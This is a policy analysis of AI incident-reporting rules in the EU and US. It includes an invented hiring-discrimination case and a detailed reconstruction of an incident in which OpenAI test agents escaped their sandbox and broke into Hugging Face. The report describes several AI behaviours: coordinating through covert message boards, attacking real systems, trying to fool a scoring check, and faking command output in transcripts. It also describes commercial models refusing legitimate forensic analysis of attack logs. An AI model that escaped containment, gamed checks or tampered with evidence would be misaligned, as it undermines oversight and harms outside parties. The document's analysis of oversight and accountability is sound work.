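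The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to start. According to its recitals, the rules were delayed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The main duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready.

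The deployer's duty in Article 26 is postponed. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, and the Omnibus did not change their start date of 2 August 2026. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a web version of the text, still gave that date in September 2026. On paper, providers of high-risk systems therefore already have to monitor them and report serious incidents.

These two articles probably have no practical effect yet, because they apply only to high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The Omnibus doesn't address this mismatch directly. On the likelier reading, the provider of a hiring system has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

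The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor could sell further copies in 2029 without any duty to report. It is unclear how this will work for software that changes every few weeks, since somebody has to decide which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

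| Duty | Who tells whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26, serious incidents | Deployer tells the provider, then the authority | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72, monitoring | Provider gathers data, partly from deployers | In force on paper since 2 August 2026; probably no effect until the dates above |
| Article 73, serious incidents | Provider tells the national authority | Same as Article 72 |
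| Article 55, serious incidents | Developer of a highly capable general-purpose model tells the EU's AI Office | In force since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

The act told the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission released a draft and a reporting form that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version. Its guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before providers of hiring systems will need it. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published guides to monitoring and to reporting serious incidents (Mondaq, *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*).

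### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and possible remedies, and to report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The act sets no deadline in days for this, but Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, does. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code uses the same limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for the same kinds of harm. It adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer then updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident,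 and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still meet the duty in Article 55, but has to show that it complies in some other way.

These staged reports suit slow investigations, such as Anthropic's into its three faults of 2025.

Under Article 55, the developer might have to report the burn in the heater case if it was serious and the model belonged to this class, because the definition includes indirect harm. But the developer doesn't know about the burn, and the AI Act does not require the retailer to tell anyone about it.

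The Commission has received at least one report about stray agents. Four security researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, between 11 May and 2 July 2026. The agents stored results there and left hints for later agents, and some tried to exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the matter promptly.

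The AI Office can also request information itself. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, some of them about safety, security and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays that in November the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again to ask how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reports the Commission had received did not give it a full count, perhaps because some incidents fell below the reporting threshold.

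### California, New York and the missing federal rule

California's law, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gets into, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
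2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk here means a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, such as through help with biological weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the deception clause can make an event reportable before it has harmed anyone, unlike the EU's definition of a serious incident.

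The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names.

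New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally tied reporting to far larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. As Sidhu and colleagues describe, the amended version adopts California's definition instead. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so a developer could have to report the same event to New York within three days and to California within fifteen. The Illinois act that introduced compulsory audits also has its own reporting duty.

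The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Companies report robotaxi crashes and medical-device injuries under rules for those industries. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give no one the power to halt a system. A state office could learn that a model was out of its developer's control and still have to rely on the developer, or on some other law, to get it switched off.

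### A hiring system that rejects disabled applicants

An invented case shows how the EU's reporting chain should work once the postponed rules apply, and how it could fail. In January 2028 a Danish vendor launches software that ranks job applicants, partly by their results in a timed online test, and a Belgian warehouse company buys it. Such software is high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting for recruitment as an example. Applicants with a disability can ask for extra time on the test, but the software still ranks them lower for using it.

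By March, 1,200 people have taken the test in the normal time, and 240 of them (20%) have got an interview. Another 90 people asked for extra time, and only two of them (about 2%) have got an interview. A recruiter notices the difference on Monday 6 March.

| Stage | What should happen | Where information can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Someone complains about an unfair rejection | Each applicant sees only their own result |
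| Employer, 6 March | Tells the vendor at once, then the Belgian authority | The recruiter treats it as a bad setting and changes it |
| Vendor, by 21 March | Reports to the authority | The vendor decides its software was not the cause |
| Authority, within 7 days of the report | Acts, and informs the equality body and the Commission | The report is too thin to show who was harmed |
| Equality body | Obtains documents through the authority | Nobody has kept the records it needs |

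The rejected applicants are the least likely to start the chain of reports. Article 26 requires the employer to tell them that it is using the system, but they can't see how other applicants fared. The recruiter could compare the two groups only because the company had recorded who asked for extra time. The Omnibus allows deployers to process sensitive data, including health data, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias, but it does not require them to check for bias.

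The recruiter then has to recognise that an unusual figure in a spreadsheet may indicate a breach of EU discrimination law. The recruiter could easily ask the vendor's help desk about settings instead. The vendor would change the weighting, close the ticket, and perhaps never learn that 88 people with disabilities had missed out on interviews.

If the employer does report a serious incident to the vendor, the vendor may disagree that anything went wrong. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that, under the draft guidance, a deployer has to file the report itself if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. That rule does not cover a vendor that answers in time but says that the software is working as designed and that the employer chose to include the timed test. The employer still has to inform the authority under Article 26, but it may be reluctant to do so after the vendor's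 assurance, especially since reporting would mean admitting that it may have broken the law itself.

The start of the 15 days is also uncertain. If they run from the recruiter's discovery, the vendor's report is due by 21 March. That deadline would have passed before the vendor heard anything if the employer had spent three weeks discussing the matter internally. The words "where applicable" could be read to mean that the vendor's time starts later. Final guidance could settle which reading is right.

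The vendor may have only two days to report if the software is treating disabled applicants the same way in several countries, because that could be a widespread infringement. It will find out only if it asks its other customers for their figures, and some of them won't have recorded who requested extra time.

If the vendor also developed the general-purpose model behind its software, the Omnibus makes the AI Office the supervisor, and the vendor reports there instead. The AI Office then has to pass the information to the authority in Denmark, where the vendor is based, although the rejected applicants are in Belgium. The Belgian authority would depend more on the employer's own notice.

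A national authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must inform bodies such as the equality commission. Under the Omnibus, those bodies ask the authority for documents, which it can request from the vendor or the employer. The reporting form could make their work harder because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the European Commission's approach to measuring impact focuses narrowly on users, who in this case are recruiters rather than the applicants the system harmed.

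Article 73 does not require anyone to tell those applicants what happened. The vendor must warn other employers if it corrects the software because the software breaks the act's rules, but a vendor that denies any fault might not warn them.

If the recruiter had made the same discovery in December 2026, the AI Act would not have required the employer to tell anyone. Discrimination law would still have applied, and an applicant could have sued. But the employer could have changed the setting without telling anyone, and the vendor's other customers would have kept using the old one.

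### Events that the rules miss

The fault the recruiter discovered was reportable because applicants had already lost their chance of an interview. If the company had found it in a trial run, nobody would have had to report it, although the vendor's other customers would have needed the warning just as much.

Internal use is another gap. Article 73 applies to systems on the EU market, so it may not cover an agent that a developer runs only for its own research. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues for extending reporting to near misses and internal use. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable in the EU but warns that similar incidents may not be.

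*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that an incident is a single event caused by a single system. The paper cites pricing algorithms that reacted to each other and pushed up prices in Germany's fuel market without any agreement. It also cites a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude.

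The criticism of the draft guidance is right, but rewriting the guidance would solve only part of the problem. The act's definition already includes indirect harm, so the final guidance could tell providers to report when their system may have contributed to an incident, even if another company's system also contributed. That would help in the hiring case if one firm supplied the test and another the ranking, because otherwise each could blame the other and neither would report. But guidance can't extend the reporting duty to fuel pricing, because the act doesn't treat it as a high-risk use.

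Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticize the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. They can complain to an authority under Article 85 if they think someone has broken the act, but a researcher who finds a strange pattern in a hiring tool may not know whether it is unlawful. A channel like California's, where anyone can report the event itself, would be easier to use.

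The order of reporting is harder to judge. Telling the provider first makes sense when people are in danger, because the provider can often fix the system for every customer, while the authority may need days to understand the problem. But it also gives the provider time to shape the deployer's view of what happened. The deployer could avoid most of the delay in telling the authority by sending the same message to both at once, much as US hospitals do after a death involving a medical device. The final EU guidance should recommend this for deaths and other severe harm.

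### The case for narrow triggers

The Frontier Model Forum's concern about overwhelming the authorities also applies to the AI Act, which requires a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. An authority might manage that for a few deaths and discrimination cases a month, but not for every odd ranking a recruiter notices.

Narrow triggers are also easier to obey and enforce. A company usually knows whether someone has died, but whether a fault could have killed someone is a matter of opinion. A duty based on opinion tends to produce either many defensive reports or very few reports. NHTSA's experience with reports of minor crashes supports some restraint in widening the triggers.

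Sidhu and colleagues, however, cite the argument that some harms look trivial individually but become severe in aggregate. The discrimination in the hiring case, like the sepsis model's missed cases, showed up only in a comparison of many people. A reporting trigger based on the severity of a single event will tend to miss such harms, however low the threshold. Requiring deployers to compare outcomes between groups regularly would catch more of them than requiring a report of every rejection.

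The argument about volume is stronger for hiring systems, which thousands of employers may use, than for the most capable models, which only a few companies develop. Those companies have the staff and logs to report more. Even so, an authority would gain little from a separate notice about each of the many cheating solutions METR found in its tests, so near misses need a severity threshold too. California attempts to set one in its clause on deception, which applies only when the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But developers make that judgement themselves, usually from records only they hold, and the state is unlikely to hear about the cases they decide not to report.

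## Who saw what in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. Agents running on the models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, whose agents did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The table shows how knowledge of the incident spread. It is based mainly on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

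| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave each other notes and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert leads to agents scanning OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server | OpenAI's security leaders, who don't grasp the importance of the notes |
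| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops them on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but nobody knows whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

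### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone. During training in May, some began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked whether another agent had a missing file. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet when they were not supposed to. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviours in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

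On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the break-in, and found that the agents were using the software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board.

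The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the first message board or understand what it meant, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. They treated the incident as a fixable server flaw. If they had known that agents in separate tests had been helping each other for weeks, they would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another way to do it. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that fixing a particular flaw is no longer enough when a system can return to the same behaviour by a different route.

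Better communication alone might not have prevented the break-in. The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board but let the test continue, so part of the failure was poor judgement. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The public learned about the late-May warning only on 26 August. Three weeks earlier, two OpenAI employees had described the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, and Küsters concluded from their talk that the agents' activity had come to light only because the server crashed. The later report showed that people at OpenAI had noticed the problem, but the warning did not reach those who could act on it. This calls for a better way to pass on warnings, whereas better monitoring helps a company that doesn't notice a problem.

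OpenAI has since changed its rules for such warnings. Its software now monitors agents' reasoning traces during more of its training and testing, and OpenAI aims to have staff notified within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the test of 27 June would probably have stopped unless someone could show that it was safe to continue. OpenAI also plans to specify who decides whether to pause tests and notify affected parties.

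OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but a kind of behaviour is easier to detect once the company has studied it closely. Küsters adds that a monitor may work well on one reasoning trace and still be useless across millions if it raises too many false alarms.

### What Hugging Face could see

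Without help from OpenAI, Hugging Face detected the intrusion. The company's security software uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine noise, and several warnings together revealed the attack. The security team cut the agents off on Monday 13 July.

It might have done so sooner. As noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains, several security tools raised signals during the attack, but the signals got too low a priority and nobody put them together in time. The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, when they took 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This delay was also internal to one company, though it lasted days rather than weeks.

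Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents had taken over the application and used it as a base for the attack, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of matching these logs with its own records. The reconstructed actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July and include two days of preparation before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

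Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company did in hours what would usually take days, and the credentials in the logs never left its systems.

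Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, met similar refusals when they used GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident. OpenAI turned off the restrictions for them. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme for trusted security users only after the companies had discovered the link. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model before they need one. A company with its own servers and engineers can do this, but a small business would probably have to hire a security firm that already has such a model.

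When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could describe the attack in some detail and had reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one without safeguards. Both guesses were wrong. A developer had reduced the model's safeguards for an internal test, which Hugging Face could not tell from its own records.

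### How the companies found the link

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity involving the software server. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but still did not connect it to Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders examined files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of OpenAI's software server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by offering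 a routine warning.

It is unclear when Hugging Face first saw the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence. If it had the name by 17 July, the companies could perhaps have found the link that day by comparing technical traces. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but the attack on OpenAI was not. Finding the link might have led OpenAI to stop the tests before 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

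Still, the delay between the companies was much shorter than the one inside OpenAI. Seven days passed between the end of the break-in and the discovery of the link, compared with about 40 days between the late-May warning and the 5 July incident. An agreement to share information with other companies would have done little to reduce the longer delay, because the leaders responding to the July incident did not have the warning. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement also would not have covered Hugging Face, which isn't a member.

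### The software vendor and other outside companies

The software server ran Artifactory, made by the company JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, separate from JFrog's cloud service, so JFrog could not watch what the agents did there. JFrog's job was to fix the flaws for everyone who used the product. OpenAI reported the first one on 6 July, a day after responders found that agents had taken over the server. It later reported others, and the two companies worked together to reproduce them and test the repairs. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws.

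OpenAI told an outside vendor about a software flaw within a day, but a warning about its agents' behaviour had not reached its own security leaders after about 40 days. Security teams have long had a standard way to report software flaws, but OpenAI's staff seem to have had no equally clear way to report that agents were cooperating when they shouldn't be.

OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help validate its main findings. According to OpenAI (2026), this work covered the agents' actions on both companies' networks and the effects on other organisations. CrowdStrike's experts assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to keep an investigation legally confidential, so it differs from an independent public review. Hugging Face brought in its own outside forensic specialists.

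Other people and companies had smaller parts in the incident, and some may have known nothing about it until OpenAI contacted them. The agents entered four accounts on four services using credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners. Modal confirmed that the agents had compromised the customer's application but not Modal's platform. That customer's machine held logs essential to Hugging Face's reconstruction, although the customer had nothing to do with either company's tests.

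### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI invited three researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out the terms of the work in detail and was published on the same day as OpenAI's.

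| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits: 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August |
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Funding | No payment, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the material from 7 July onwards |
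| Questions | Which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed |
| Excluded | OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs; the extent of the security breach; how the behaviour arose in training |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |

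The researchers began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a larger set, selected by searching for ExploitGym runs that mentioned the main message board. This let them study agents that had used the board without attacking Hugging Face. They also learned from the larger set that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in the agents' plan, was part of an agent's name.

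They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They estimate that their transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages and capture a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. The gaps seem to come mostly from technical resets and transcripts that ended early.

Some other limits are harder to measure. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and although the researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, they could not rule it out. They could not test the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

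The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, faking the output of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the researchers found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but the researchers might have missed more skilful ones.

OpenAI limited direct quotations from reasoning traces to thirty and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They acknowledge that some of their drafting choices were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by the report's conclusions.

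The scope leaves a bigger gap than the redactions do, because the researchers could not examine the late-May warning or OpenAI's decisions in June and July. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The explanation for the longest delay therefore comes only from OpenAI, which was still reviewing how that delay had happened as of 26 August. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question.

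### Facts that needed more than one party

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have identified the intruder with confidence from its own evidence. OpenAI had the credentials its agents had collected but did not know that someone had used them in a break-in. Hugging Face knew an intruder had stolen the credentials, but did not know that OpenAI's agents had left them in files. The comparison on 20 July joined the two companies' investigations.

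Establishing the extent of the damage also required both companies' records. OpenAI's report describes agents running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloading four private code repositories. On 13 July, the agents also altered a private repository and proposed adding the change to its main code, but the change never reached a product. Only Hugging Face could check the effect on its customers. It verified that its published software was intact and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym.

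It took longer to establish why the agents did it. ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to get a secret code. In July both companies thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes. They had read that the scoring program would also check how they got the codes, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to learn how that check worked so they could fool it.

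OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in. OpenAI could also compare the agents' discussions with its past test results. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Hugging Face could not have discovered either fact. OpenAI had evidence for both, but its first public explanation, a day after it found the link, was incomplete.

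The invited researchers sometimes supplied details that OpenAI left out of its report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report does not give the agents' instructions. Wijk and colleagues don't print them in full either, but they say the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw. This makes it less likely that the agents misunderstood the task.

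The accounts still differ on some points. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, shows agents running commands with full control of the Modal customer's machine from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first commands there at 08:30 and full control at 11:34. The difference doesn't change the main story, but the two companies evidently did not reconcile every entry, even though OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report (Fortune, 2026).

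### What regulators did

Regulators supplied none of the main facts. According to Herbosch, OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Lawyers and policy experts disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch argues that the AI Act required a report. Küsters thinks it probably did not, because the act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and its reporting duty applies to models already on the market. The research model was unreleased and the test was internal.

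This argument is strong for the research model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only about 5% of the agents involved used Sol, but one of those ran commands on a Hugging Face server and another copied private data. If Sol was already on the EU market, testing it again probably should not remove the duty to report what it did. The harm would still have to be serious enough to qualify, which is easier to argue because the EU's Code of Practice explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report incidents during testing, which would be better than leaving each developer to interpret the exemption.

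The AI Office had little power to investigate in July. It gained the authority to demand documents and access to models on 2 August, when the unit responsible had 36 staff, according to The Next Web. It could use those powers when it later asked OpenAI about the number and effects of incidents. A Commission spokesman said of OpenAI's separate report about the German wiki that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

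Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

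Snow's conclusion is probably right, but he gave it 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published evidence that agents had tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The state could have asked whether this brought the incident under SB 53's clause on deception, since ExploitGym measures hacking ability and isn't designed to provoke deception. The clause might still not have applied, because the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

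The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered this incident. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed it, but since the incident has called for strengthening SB 53.

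OpenAI also contacted law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the federal anti-hacking law. Members of Congress have demanded records from OpenAI with little success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, and the FTC followed with subpoenas in October. Investigators in either inquiry could ask about matters METR and Redwood agreed to leave out, including who at OpenAI knew about the message board in May and whom they told.

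## Who should lead the investigation of a serious incident?

By the end of August 2026, there were three substantial accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face and OpenAI each wrote one, and researchers from METR and Redwood wrote the third at OpenAI's invitation. No public authority had published anything comparable. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI contrast this with plane crashes and chemical explosions, where government experts arrive with legal power to demand evidence. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do the same for AI.

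### Four possible leaders

The developer can investigate its own incident or invite outsiders to do it. A regulator can also investigate under its own powers, or a standing board that only does investigations can take the case. The table compares these four options, with times from the OpenAI and Waymo cases.

| Who leads | Access | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
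| Developer | All its own records, nobody else's | Starts within hours | Knows the system best | None | Developer decides |
| Invited outsiders | What the developer agrees to show | OpenAI: 8 days to start, 36 to publish | High, but few people | Own conclusions, but no right to return | Developer can redact |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | NHTSA: 47 days to its formal questions | Often thin on AI | Independent of the company, but may share the blame | Often confidential |
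| Standing board | What the law lets it demand, plus help from those involved | NTSB: 39 days to first findings, often a year or more to a cause | Its own investigators and the companies' engineers | Independent of company and regulator | Publishes its findings |

The developer has to start the investigation, whoever leads it later, because nobody else can stop the agents and save the logs within hours. OpenAI's incomplete first explanation of the attack suggests that the developer is a poor choice to lead the rest. A company committee separate from the teams involved would do better than those teams. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee that advises its board of directors, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) has asked when that committee learned of the breaches and what part it played in the investigation. But even with a diligent committee, the company would still control what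 the public reads.

A regulator can demand information that a company would rather leave out, but it usually takes longer to start investigating. The FTC sent its subpoenas 85 days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

### The dispute over invited investigators

Critics of the METR and Redwood investigation object mainly that OpenAI controlled it. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the scope to one week. The agreed period was actually 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period.

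The investigation's agreed period began after most of the activity on a German wiki where agents had posted messages for weeks. Outside researchers with no special access uncovered that activity instead. Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had given METR any data on the wiki. He also cited an OpenAI employee's remark to *Time* that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. An investigation of one incident over fixed dates can't show whether that is true.

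A company can also point to an invited report instead of giving a fuller answer. When Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked OpenAI for its logs, the company referred him on 31 August to its own publications and to the METR and Redwood report. In a second letter, Casar's office called the response insufficient because OpenAI had still not released the logs.

In METR's defence, no law required OpenAI to give outside investigators access. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew that a report that embarrassed OpenAI too much could lead other developers to refuse outside investigators. OpenAI also gave them a lot, including unredacted transcripts, unusually high usage limits and staff time in the middle of a crisis. They arrived while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and their findings informed its own report. Much of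 what critics know about the investigation's limits comes from the researchers' own account.

METR was right to accept these terms, since the alternative was probably no outside account. Its report deserves a good deal of trust on what the agents did, but the critics are right that there is still no independent account of what OpenAI knew and when. METR's openness about how it drafted the report strengthens the case for giving investigators legal powers. An investigator with a right to the evidence would not have to consider whether a harsh report might stop it from being invited again.

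### How the aviation model works

The NTSB, which is already investigating one of Waymo's school bus violations, has such powers. It has five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. After a major air crash, it works roughly as follows:

1. A team goes to the site and takes control of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The aircraft's operator has to preserve both, along with its records.
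2. The NTSB names "parties", which are organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved and who can supply qualified technical people. They usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, also takes part. Lawyers, insurers and people representing claimants cannot serve for a party.
3. The parties' engineers join groups on subjects such as engines or air traffic control. An NTSB investigator leads each group, and the groups establish the facts.
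4. The parties can submit their own view of the cause, but they have no part in the NTSB's analysis. Its staff draft the report, and the five members vote on the "probable cause".
5. The board makes recommendations. The Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days and give reasons for any it rejects.

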